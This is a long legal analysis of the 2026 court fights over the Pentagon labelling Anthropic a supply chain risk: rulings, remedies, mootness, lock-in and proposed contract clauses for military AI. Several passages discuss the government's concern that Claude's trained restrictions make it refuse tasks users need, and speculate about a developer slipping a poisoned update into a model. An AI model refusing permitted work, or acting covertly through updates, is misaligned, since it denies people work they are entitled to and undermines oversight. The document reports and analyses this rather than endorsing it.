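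Katsas then cited occasions when these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the recent dispute over a military operation abroad. He thought the dispute had left the Department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

Lin had considered much the same history and gave it little weight. Anthropic had fixed the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it had not objected to the military operation. Michael had described that use as clearly permitted, which makes it harder to believe that the Department was really unsure about its contract.

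One problem with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning is that it shifts between contractual limits and limits trained into the model. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were contract terms, which cannot make a model refuse anything. Claude's trained restrictions can, but the Department could find many of them by testing. The majority's worry is reasonable only for refusals that testing would miss, perhaps because no tester imagined some of the requests that arise on a battlefield. Such refusals are a real problem with language models, including those whose developers never meant to restrain the military.

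The two courts also asked different questions. Lin asked whether Anthropic would sabotage the Department, while Katsas asked whether Claude might fail to do what the Department wanted. The answer to the first question was almost certainly no, and the answer to the second was obviously yes. Which question matters depends on what "manipulate" means, so much of the dispute over evidence is really about how to define that word.

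### Less intrusive measures

Hegseth made the required finding about less intrusive measures in both cases. In California, Lin found no sign that anyone had considered such measures. The file contained the required sentence several times, and the six letters to Congress were identical. Michael later swore that the Department had considered alternatives, but he did not name any.

The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The government replied that this would not keep Claude out of other contractors' work. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover the ordinary version of Claude, but the Department could also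 have written a contract clause keeping Claude out of work done for it, without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a statute with the same requirement, so the wording cannot explain the different results. The two courts differed in how much proof they required that an official had actually considered the alternatives. The majority's approach is easier to defend if the risk is that Claude will refuse a task, because almost any alternative that kept Claude would also keep its training. But if the risk is a poisoned update, the Department could have kept the version it had already tested and refused new ones.

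### Urgency and due process

The Department gave Anthropic no hearing before either designation, so Anthropic had to ask it to reconsider afterward. The Department reaffirmed its decision on June 3, 91 days after Anthropic received the two letters and 15 days after the D.C. Circuit heard oral argument. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Anthropic had to file a second petition to protect its right to challenge the reaffirmation. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, the court combined the two cases and asked for another round of briefs, which Henderson would not have asked for.

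Katsas thought it was enough that the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest them. Lin thought Anthropic should have had that chance before the government acted. She relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own decision in the Hesai case, issued nine days before her ruling.

The statutes partly explain why the two rulings differ. Hegseth used the emergency procedure in section 4713, which allows a hearing after the designation. Section 3252 has no equivalent, so Lin had to decide from the Constitution alone whether the government could delay the hearing. She accepted that it often could, for example with a hostile foreign supplier.

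But a finding of urgency still has to be believable. In early March, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline allowed an officer to keep using Claude into August, so it is hard to see why Anthropic could not have had two weeks in March to write a reply.

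The government's best answer is that the deadline was long because Claude was deeply embedded, not because it was safe. A hospital that discovers a fault in its ventilators might stop buying them that day and still need months to replace the ones in use. The Department could also have wanted to stop contractors from building Claude into new systems while it removed Claude from existing ones. This would justify a quick freeze on new work, which the Department could have imposed while it waited for Anthropic's reply.

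The timing of a hearing also affects how willing officials are to change course. To do so by June, the Department would have had to admit its mistake about access to deployed models while defending itself in two courts.

### Speech or a contract term

Both courts agreed, in effect, that the government may not punish a company for its opinions about AI, but they disagreed about whether it had done so. Katsas found that the Department had excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept a term the Department considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that the government had not shown it would have acted without that criticism.

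Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports Katsas's version, since he demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses and did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. The Department had also given Anthropic a security clearance and a large contract even though the company had been calling for AI regulation for years.

Lin answered that the company had privately refused the terms for months without anyone calling it a risk. Nobody raised a designation until the disagreement reached the press. Amodei had published a long essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed them with the *New York Times* on February 12, so the February 24 ultimatum came during a public argument. This earlier publicity resolves the weak point in her March opinion, that Hegseth had made his threat before Amodei publicly refused.

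Lin also had a written explanation from Michael, who said that Anthropic went from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations, partly because of its conduct in the press. Trump and Hegseth had both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Since the private emails were polite and Anthropic had offered to leave, Lin took the accusation to refer to public pressure. It could also mean that Anthropic would not give in.

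The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash for a Kansas county and lost his contract after criticizing its commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him, but told judges to weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin decided that this balancing test did not apply, because a customer has no power to tell other companies whom they may trade with. She added that Anthropic would win even if the test did apply.

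That part of her reasoning fits the California case much better than the one in Washington. When the Department keeps a product out of its own systems, it acts much like an ordinary customer, and only the rules for contractors and the label go further. So Lin and Katsas might have disagreed less if they had been reviewing the same action. They still read the same memorandum differently, and it is hard to explain why Michael wrote so much about the press if only the contract mattered.

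The government's two defenses were also hard to reconcile. It answered the First Amendment claim by arguing that the designation was about a refused contract term. But it argued that Anthropic was a security risk because the company might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin pointed out that signing the contract would not have helped if that were true. She may have read too much into a lawyer's sentence, since Hegseth had plainly offered to drop the threat if Amodei signed. But that offer suggests Hegseth did not think Anthropic was a saboteur, since signing a contract would not make a saboteur trustworthy.

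The D.C. Circuit's broad definition reduces the problem. If a restriction is itself the risk, the refused term and the security threat are nearly the same thing, and the government no longer has to show that anyone would commit sabotage. If the full court narrows the definition, the First Amendment ruling will also be harder to defend.

### Pretext

Lin concluded that the official reasons for the section 3252 designation were probably invented afterward. Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The only earlier document was a vendor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after the ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. Anthropic had worked with federal agencies for several years, and nobody had recorded a concern about it as a supply chain risk.

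The government's next actions made this look worse. On April 7, Anthropic announced a program to use Mythos, a powerful new model, to find and fix security flaws in important software. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Department of War, and would be unlikely to run software from a company it believed might sabotage its systems.

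Katsas's view of the case can explain some of this behavior. If the only problem was a missing contract term, Michael had reason to keep negotiating, because a signature would have solved it. His email telling Amodei they were "very close" is damaging only if he thought the company was hostile, but he had written two days earlier that it was. A signature also would not have removed the restrictions trained into Claude, which the majority treated as central to the risk.

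Other judges may be less willing than Lin to infer a hidden motive. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled against federal employees' unions that had challenged an executive order as retaliation. It found that the order had a legitimate basis in national security and that hostile talking points released with it did not prove otherwise. Lin distinguished the case because the hostility toward Anthropic was in the official actions themselves. The government will probably rely on that precedent if her ruling reaches the Ninth Circuit.

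### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Federal appeals courts seldom grant such requests, which require the approval of a majority of the active judges. Anthropic argued that the questions were exceptionally important and that the panel had departed from Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and from Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

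Its main objection is that the majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility. Suppose a company sells the Army a drone deliberately designed not to fly near civilian airports. That limit could stop a soldier from using the drone, so if motive is irrelevant, the drone looks like a supply chain risk. The same goes for a truck with a speed limiter, or a database that locks out a user after too many wrong passwords. Congress probably did not mean to put ordinary safety features in the same category as foreign spyware.

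The petition also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that section 4713 normally requires. This argument may appeal more to cautious judges, who could hold that the Department had shown no emergency without deciding what "manipulate" means or addressing Hegseth's motives. But winning on this ground might gain Anthropic much less, since the Department could give the company a hearing and exclude it again.

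Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's larger warning that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for turning down the Pentagon. Besides losing a sale, a supplier that refuses a term now also risks losing its place in other contractors' work for the Department and being known as a danger to national security.

### The reply

Supporters of the government deny that motive should matter. Thayer, who wrote the only outside brief on the Department's side, argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to an important technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. This makes a lot of sense, because a soldier whose equipment stops working is in the same danger whatever the maker's motive.

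The Department could also reply that its power is not unchecked. The statute covers only certain information technology, and the secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security. Nobody could honestly make that finding about a speed limiter. A supplier can then ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision, as Anthropic did. How much this review protects suppliers depends on how closely the court examines the secretary's findings, and in Anthropic's case the majority did not examine them very closely.

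*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), an article on a conservative legal blog, presents the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, a point that both Lin and Anthropic agreed with. Anthropic contested the Pentagon's power to attach an official warning to the company and require other contractors to act on it.

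Thayer's argument is therefore a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to use Section 4713. That statute was written for spies and saboteurs, and it is awkward to use against a supplier that put its objections in the contract. Congress could pass a law allowing the Department to exclude any product whose maker limits its military use, but it would have to decide how far that power should go and what process a company should receive.

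### Where the cases stand

The petition was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case. One reason to agree is that Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, although Henderson, the dissenter, is a Republican appointee. If the court takes the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to intervene.

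The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of the March injunction to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. That ruling has come, but it may not last. Lin's August decision has made the appeal less important, because a court's final order normally replaces a preliminary injunction. The government must challenge the August decision itself to undo her findings on retaliation and due process.

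The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit on the constitutional questions, and it would apply a different statute to a much broader set of actions. It could uphold Lin's ruling without contradicting Katsas. But if it adopted her view that the Department's reasons were a pretext, two appeals courts would have given opposite accounts of the same memorandum, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

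### What neither court decided

Neither court ruled on whether the Department must respect a usage restriction. Anthropic did not claim that the Department had broken one, or ask either court to strike down Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" clauses in every AI contract. Lin's ruling protects a company from being punished for arguing publicly for its restrictions, but gives no company a right to have them accepted. Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, it might still be unwilling to sign the contracts it could then compete for.

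The D.C. Circuit did not decide that usage restrictions are unlawful either. A developer can still offer them and the Department can agree to them, as it did for two years. But if the ruling stands, a developer takes a much bigger risk by refusing to give them up, particularly if it has also trained its model to refuse some requests. Trained limits, unlike contract terms, work without a lawsuit, and the majority treated them as evidence against the company that built them. A developer that wants to keep selling to the Department now has a reason to rely on contract terms alone, which the Department can break without the developer finding out.

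## Remedies, mootness and the pace of deployment

The Department's deadline for removing Claude passed 23 days before the D.C. Circuit decided whether excluding it was legal. Anthropic lost, but even a win would have come too late to keep Claude in use during the case. The table counts days from February 27, 2026, when Trump and Hegseth posted their announcements.

| Day | Date | In court | At the Department |
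|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 27 | | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 7 | March 6 | | Order to remove Claude within 180 days |
| 10 | March 9 | Anthropic files both suits | |
| 20 | March 19 | | Anthropic receives the evidence against it |
| 27 | March 26 | California injunction | |
| 40 | April 8 | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | |
| 81 | May 19 | D.C. Circuit hears argument | |
| 96 | June 3 | | Hegseth refuses to reconsider |
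| 181 | August 27 | California judgment | |
| 187 | September 2 | | The 180 days end |
| 196 | September 11 | | Some classified work still runs on Claude |
| 210 | September 25 | D.C. Circuit judgment | |
| 228 | October 13 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | |

### The removal order

The Department's chief information officer gave every part of the Department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. Officials also had to remove them from the lists and marketplaces the Department uses to buy technology, and write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. Bot Mutiny dates the order March 6, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it March 5, which would move the deadline from September 2 to September 1.

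The Department missed the deadline for at least some of its classified work. Neither court had stopped the migration, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that it was still under way.

The Department may have extended its own deadline for removing Anthropic's products. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all of them by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on a memo that Breaking Defense obtained. The article says that date is earlier than the Pentagon's deadline. That makes more sense if the Pentagon had already extended its deadline, because the original 180 days ended on September 1 or 2.

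Lin later ruled that the Department's removal order was illegal because it relied on Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The ruling did not keep Claude on military networks. The Department still had the section 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit then upheld, and it could have stopped using Claude without any designation.

The D.C. Circuit might have ruled before the deadline if the Department had heard Anthropic's side earlier. Hegseth's refusal to reconsider came after oral argument and led to another round of briefs. The last brief arrived on August 3, according to the D.C. Circuit docket, and the judgment followed 53 days later. Nothing indicates that the Department planned this delay. But an agency that postpones a hearing until the middle of a lawsuit can prolong the case and keep carrying out its decision in the meantime.

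### Setting a decision aside, or sending it back

When a court finds an agency's decision unlawful, it usually orders vacatur, which cancels the decision. It can instead order remand without vacatur, which sends the decision back for the agency to fix but leaves it in force. Judges choose by weighing how serious the errors are against how much disruption vacatur would cause, particularly if the agency could soon make the same decision again.

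In 2012 the Ninth Circuit left a flawed environmental approval in force because canceling it would have delayed a nearly finished power plant in Southern California. The judges feared blackouts and the economic damage from stopping a billion-dollar project.

This test is a problem for anyone challenging a military AI system already in use. Suppose Congress required independent testing of targeting models, and the Department installed one at 40 bases without that testing. Before installation, a judge could simply cancel the approval. A year later, the judge would hear that crews had trained on the model and had no replacement, and might leave it running while the Department did the tests. Deploying quickly can therefore improve the Department's position in court.

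Government lawyers asked Lin to leave the section 3252 designation in force even if she found it unlawful. They relied on three D.C. Circuit cases in which the court had done this for other security designations. In the latest, from August 2026, the court left the Chinese sensor maker Hesai on a Pentagon list although the Pentagon had not given it a fair chance to respond.

The two older cases involved Iranian opposition groups on the State Department's terrorist list. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the department had denied the groups due process by listing them without notice. The court left the listings in force, and the department kept the groups on the list after hearing from them. In July 2010 the court found a procedural mistake in the department's refusal to remove the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), and again sent the decision back without canceling it.

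The State Department then took so long that the PMOI returned to court. In June 2012, almost two years after the group won its case, the judges gave Secretary of State Hillary Clinton four months to decide and said they would cancel the listing themselves if she did not. She removed the group that September. An AI developer in the same position could win its case and remain excluded while the Defense Department twice replaced the model it uses.

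Lin vacated Anthropic's designation because its flaws were substantive as well as procedural. In the three D.C. Circuit cases, the government could have fixed its mistake by sharing evidence and considering the response. But a hearing would not change Lin's findings that Anthropic fell outside section 3252 and that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

Her preliminary injunction affected the other half of the test. By then it had blocked the designation for five months, and the government could not point to any resulting harm. Without those five months, government lawyers could have warned her of dangers that nobody could check. The early order thus helped Anthropic get a stronger final remedy.

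Leaving a designation in force while officials correct a mistake is sometimes sensible. If they had good evidence that a supplier was working for a foreign intelligence service but forgot to send the supplier a letter, few people would want a judge to let it back onto classified networks in the meantime. The PMOI case suggests that leaving the designation in force only until a fixed date is a better compromise than an open-ended remand. Setting that date from the start would give the agency a reason to hurry.

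### Permanent injunctions

Vacatur cancels one decision but does not stop officials from making a similar one the next day. A permanent injunction orders them not to. To get one, the plaintiff must win the case and then meet much the same tests of harm and public interest as for a preliminary injunction.

The government argued that Anthropic did not need both vacatur and an injunction. It relied on a 2010 case about genetically modified alfalfa, in which the Supreme Court said a court should not add an injunction if vacatur alone would solve the problem. Lin replied that vacatur would not reach Trump's order to every agency and would not stop officials from carrying it out again or finding new ways to retaliate.

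Government lawyers also pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen and that it had kept its federal contracts. Lin thought this showed only that her preliminary injunction had worked. According to Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, the company would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Department-related customers if the measures took effect again.

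Lin denied the government's request for even a seven-day pause. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her final order permanently blocks the challenged measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another provider. If the Department declined to renew a contract, Anthropic would have to prove that the reason was retaliation rather than price, performance or the missing "any lawful use" clause.

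### A late hearing as a cure

Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. Anthropic argued that there was no emergency, but the D.C. Circuit majority found that any error was harmless.

On March 19, the Department sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its evidence. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth then refused to change his decision. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's conclusion that Anthropic, having "already mounted a failed challenge", could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had hurt it.

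The practical argument for this is that judges do not like to order an agency to repeat a step that would change nothing, and the APA requires them to consider whether an error was prejudicial. If Hegseth had Anthropic's full response in June and still wanted to exclude the company, he would probably have excluded it in March even with that response.

A failed appeal to Hegseth is weak evidence of what he would have done earlier, because by June he had publicly called his decision final and was defending it in two courts. Michael was also telling Amodei in March that they were close to a deal, so the outcome was not obviously fixed.

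Lin applied a stricter test in her case, excusing a procedural mistake only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. She also quoted the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the Hesai case, in which the court said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic 38 days after the Hesai opinion.

The majority could distinguish Anthropic's case because the Department had since considered and rejected its response. But that distinction gives agencies a bad incentive. An agency that skips the hearing could hold one later, reject everything the company says, and cite the rejection to show that the delay was harmless. An official with an open mind might reverse the decision and have to admit the mistake.

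The holding may have harmed Anthropic less than it seems. If the judges had found the missing notice harmful, they might still have left the designation in force while the Department held a proper hearing, as they did for Hesai. The rule is a greater danger to the next supplier, because it would let the Department start removing a product before its maker has seen any evidence.

### When a case becomes moot

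Federal courts can decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief, and the court must then dismiss it even if both sides want an answer. Captain Smith's case became moot because he had left the campaign against the Islamic State by the time the D.C. Circuit considered his challenge to its legality.

Hegseth's June decision raised the question of whether the earlier decision Anthropic was challenging was now outdated. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that both sides thought the court could still rule. Anthropic also complained that the government should have told it about the June decision sooner. The docket shows that Anthropic filed a supplemental brief at 12:22 p.m. on June 4 and told the court that evening that it had received the decision, dated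 June 3, which may explain the complaint.

Removing Claude did not make the case moot either, because the designation still keeps Anthropic out of future contracts and other companies' work for the Department, and canceling it would lift those restrictions. A supplier removed from a network can therefore continue its lawsuit, but someone who wants that network to follow a usage restriction may have nothing left to enforce.

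#### Stopping just before a ruling

The doctrine of voluntary cessation is meant to prevent a defendant from avoiding a loss by stopping its conduct just before a judge rules and starting again afterward. The case continues unless the defendant makes it "absolutely clear" that the conduct is not reasonably likely to happen again. Lin applied this rule to the government, which was still defending the measures against Anthropic and would not agree to an order blocking them.

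The rule also applies in national security cases. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued in 2013 over his placement on the No Fly List. He alleged that FBI agents had offered to help take him off it if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 and later declared that, based on the information it then had, it would not put him back on the list. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that his case was not moot, because the government had not ruled out listing him again for the same conduct. The ruling came almost 11 years after he sued, and it only allowed his case to continue.

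A formal change in the law is more likely to end a case. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that gun owners' challenge to New York City's limits on transporting handguns was moot because the city and state had changed the rules. If a court seemed likely to strike down a policy on AI surveillance, the Department could similarly issue a narrower policy shortbefore the ruling and ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge agreed, the plaintiffs would have to start again.

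If a case becomes moot on appeal, the higher court often vacates the lower court's ruling. A plaintiff can then lose a precedent as well as a remedy. The losing side usually cannot get a ruling vacated by deliberately ending the dispute, but it may be hard to prove why the Department replaced a model.

A claim for money is much harder to make moot, because a court can still order payment for past events. APA plaintiffs usually cannot claim damages, so their cases are more likely to become moot than those of people who sue a company. The developer with a contract claim in the Claims Court has an advantage, because the Department cannot end that claim by switching to another model.

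#### Disputes that are too short to finish

A court may hear a case about conduct that has already ended if the conduct is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The plaintiff must show that this kind of conduct ends too quickly to be fully litigated, and that the plaintiff can reasonably expect to face the same conduct again.

Kingdomware, a small business owned by a veteran, used this exception in a procurement case. In 2012 the Department of Veterans Affairs bought an emergency notification service for some of its medical centers from a company not owned by a veteran. Kingdomware argued that the law required the department to consider veteran-owned businesses first. The contract ended in May 2013, but the Supreme Court still heard the case in 2016 because two years is too short for full judicial review of a contract and Kingdomware was likely to compete for more contracts. The Court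 ruled unanimously for Kingdomware.

This is encouraging for AI developers, since a military AI agreement may well last two years or less. A developer that regularly bids for such work could challenge a contract term even after the contract had ended. It would first have to protest in time, and winning would not get it the old contract. Kingdomware's victory helped veterans who bid for later work.

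The sergeant who objects to launching autonomous drones would have more trouble. A nine-month deployment is short enough, but she must also show that she is likely to receive the same order again. She might be able to show this if her unit was due to return to combat, but probably not if she had left the Army. A class action could help, because once a judge has approved a class, the case can usually continue after the original plaintiff's claim ends.

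### Evidence of lock-in

Anthropic's case is still live, but the company may find it hard to regain its place. Deployment lock-in occurs when a system is so embedded in operations, or its rival so fully removed, that reversal is impractical.

The Department spent much of 2026 building an alternative to Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Vincent reported that by September the Department had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use more widely.

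Claude had been part of Maven and other classified software. Any model that replaces it has to pass security tests, and the people who use the new model have to learn where it fails. After going through this once, the Department would have little interest in repeating it just because a court had removed a label from the old supplier.

New companies cannot enter this market quickly. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, more than twice as long as the D.C. Circuit took to decide the company's case. At that pace, a startup that began the process on the day Hegseth posted his ban would receive its clearance in late August 2027. If all current suppliers accept "any lawful use", the Department could have no cleared supplier with stricter terms for a long time. Anthropic might return faster, since a supply chain designation does not by itself revoke a clearance.

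Contractors also began to leave before any judge had ruled on the merits. Lin found that one Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Defense contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and many wanted to end it. Trade associations told her that some members had to reengineer their products to keep their Department contracts.

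A court can allow these companies to use Claude again, but it cannot make them do so. A contractor that has rebuilt its software around another model would have to pay to convert it back, and might then face a new designation or a reversal on appeal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars.

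### Evidence against lock-in

The strongest evidence against lock-in is that the Department expected to move its classified work from Claude to other models within about seven months, even though commanders reportedly depended on Claude. If it can make that switch, it could also replace Claude's successor if it wanted to.

AI models also become outdated quickly. The D.C. Circuit majority made this point to explain why Anthropic would keep its influence over Claude, writing that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". But the need for new models also gives competitors regular chances to win the work.

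During the five months under Lin's injunction, civilian agencies could go back to using Claude without any reported harm. That period showed little about the military, because the section 4713 designation remained in force at the Department throughout. Better evidence is that the Department kept Claude on some classified systems for more than six months after calling it a significant risk, and the government never told Lin of any sabotage.

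Other parts of the government remained open to using Anthropic's models. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. In April the White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use the model. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that a deal offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user would run until October 31. A one-month extension is a weak commitment, but it kept Claude available to civilian officials while the military was removing it.

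This suggests that the Department is not locked into any particular model, though it may be more locked into its contract terms. Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so the "any lawful use" clause can remain in force when the supplier changes. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. Anthropic might win its place back with a better model, but it would still have to negotiate over that clause.

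An AI model may be harder to replace in a weapon than in office software. An analyst can learn a new chatbot in an afternoon, but a drone's model has to work with the drone's sensors and controls and with the tactics its crew has practiced, so replacing it could mean testing the whole weapon again. The quick replacement of Claude is therefore only weak evidence that the Department could remove an unlawful targeting system after a court ruling.

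### Rulings that are valid but change little

The ACLU's phone records case was not moot when the ACLU won in May 2015, since the NSA was still collecting the records. But the judges did not order the agency to stop, because the law it relied on was about to expire and Congress was debating what to do.

Congress banned the bulk collection in June but allowed 180 days for the change. The ACLU asked the court to stop the program during that period. In October the judges refused, reasoning that Congress had wanted an orderly transition. The collection ended on November 29, almost seven months after the court had found it illegal. The ruling strengthened the case for reform while Congress was deciding, but it did not protect anyone's phone records that summer.

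If the full D.C. Circuit canceled the designation in 2027, contractors could use Claude for military work again and Anthropic would lose a damaging label. But by then the Department would probably have been using other models on its classified networks for months. The government could also ask the Supreme Court to step in, and Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Department, signed in July 2025, would have run out in the summer of 2027 anyway.

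Such a ruling would be more valuable to companies that had not yet clashed with the Department. They could refuse a contract term knowing the secretary could not treat the refusal as sabotage. That protection could affect what restrictions they asked for in their next contracts, even if Claude never returned to Maven.

A late ruling would do less for people whom an unlawful system has already harmed. A judge could order the Department to delete its files on people who attended protests, but other agencies might have copied the files by then. If an autonomous weapon had killed the wrong person, a court could at most forbid further attacks.

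## Writing limits that courts can enforce in time

Drafters of a contract or statute can decide what happens while a case is pending, even though they cannot make judges work much faster. A seven-month case does little harm if the disputed system cannot be used until the court rules. Drafters can also give a plaintiff evidence and a right to sue from the first day.

### What other developers signed

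By May 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted "any lawful purpose" or similar terms for classified military work, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) provides the most detailed public text, quoting several clauses of the contract. Google's contract is classified, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports.

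| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published clauses | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses that its policy allows | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance, perhaps with an exception |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or Department policy requires human control | Not "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
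| Safety settings | Trained into the model | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Can the developer see violations? | No | OpenAI says it can | Not public |

The difference over safety settings comes from Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google has no veto over how the government uses its models. According to Engadget, the terms say the Department should not use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that condition also applies to surveillance, Google has accepted domestic mass surveillance as long as a person oversees it. Covering surveillance and weapons in separate sentences would have removed the ambiguity.

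OpenAI's clause on weapons has a different weakness. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this. The passage on testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the passage on human control has no date, and a judge could read "applicable DoD directives" to mean the directives in force at the time of use. An unpublished clause may settle the matter. A drafter who wants to freeze the rules should attach a copy of them and state that later changes count only if they are stricter.

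The surveillance clause is better because it names "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which covers the data purchases that the Stored Communications Act misses. But it forbids only "deliberate" tracking, which leaves the problem of proving intent.

### Clauses for a contract

A definition is easier to enforce if it describes something that would show up in a log. For example, a contract could forbid using the model to attach names to the location records of more than 50 people in the United States in any month, unless a court order covers each of them. A judge could apply that without asking about anyone's intentions or deferring to the Department's view of what is lawful. But a fixed number will sometimes block a good use, such as finding people after an earthquake. An analyst could also divide a large search among several colleagues, so the limit should apply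 to the whole unit.

A developer with little bargaining power should ask for logging first, because the other clauses are useless if nobody learns of a breach. OpenAI can rely on its own cloud monitoring and on cleared engineers working with the Department. A developer whose model runs on the Department's own systems could instead ask for a complete log and a cleared auditor to read it every three months.

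Logs of classified work are an attractive target for spies, and the government can keep them out of court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court found that state secrets prevented a ruling on the contractors' main defense and left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. The contract should therefore require the auditor to state in a short unclassified finding whether a breach occurred.

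When a developer sells through a platform company, the developer's restrictions need to appear in the platform company's contract with the Department. That contract should also name the developer as an intended beneficiary. The Federal Circuit lets such a beneficiary sue the government, but in 2005 it rejected a claim by Flexfab, a hose maker, because the official with authority over the contract had not intended to benefit the company. The contracting officer should therefore sign the clause that names the developer. The Department may well refuse, since two companies could then sue it under one contract.

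Statutes need the same care. A bill in the U.S. Congress would apply to companies that develop frontier models for the Department, or provide them to it, under certain contracts. A developer that sells only to Palantir could argue that it provides nothing to the Department.

If the Department had to notify the developer before a disputed use, the developer could object while a remedy still mattered. Notice before each strike would be unworkable because strikes can happen too quickly. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon statement that xAI's Grok contributed to work in Maven supporting strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Notice is more realistic for a new program or a new user. OpenAI's deal already has a similar requirement, because the Department needs a new agreement before the NSA or its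 other intelligence agencies can use the service. In an emergency, the Department could give notice afterward, though officials might then classify every use as an emergency.

If the parties agree on damages in the contract, a court does not have to put a dollar value on a broken principle. But the agreed sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the harm. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a fixed charge for the late inspection of dried eggs that had still arrived on time, calling it a penalty. The sum also needs a cap, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not provided. A low cap could make things worse, because the Department might treat the damages as a fee for breaking the limits.

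Because a right to withdraw service avoids the courts, it is the fastest contractual remedy and the one the military likes least. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes fears that companies selling missile defense as a subscription could shut it off "for arbitrary reasons". After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department could also cite a right to withdraw as evidence of a supply chain risk.

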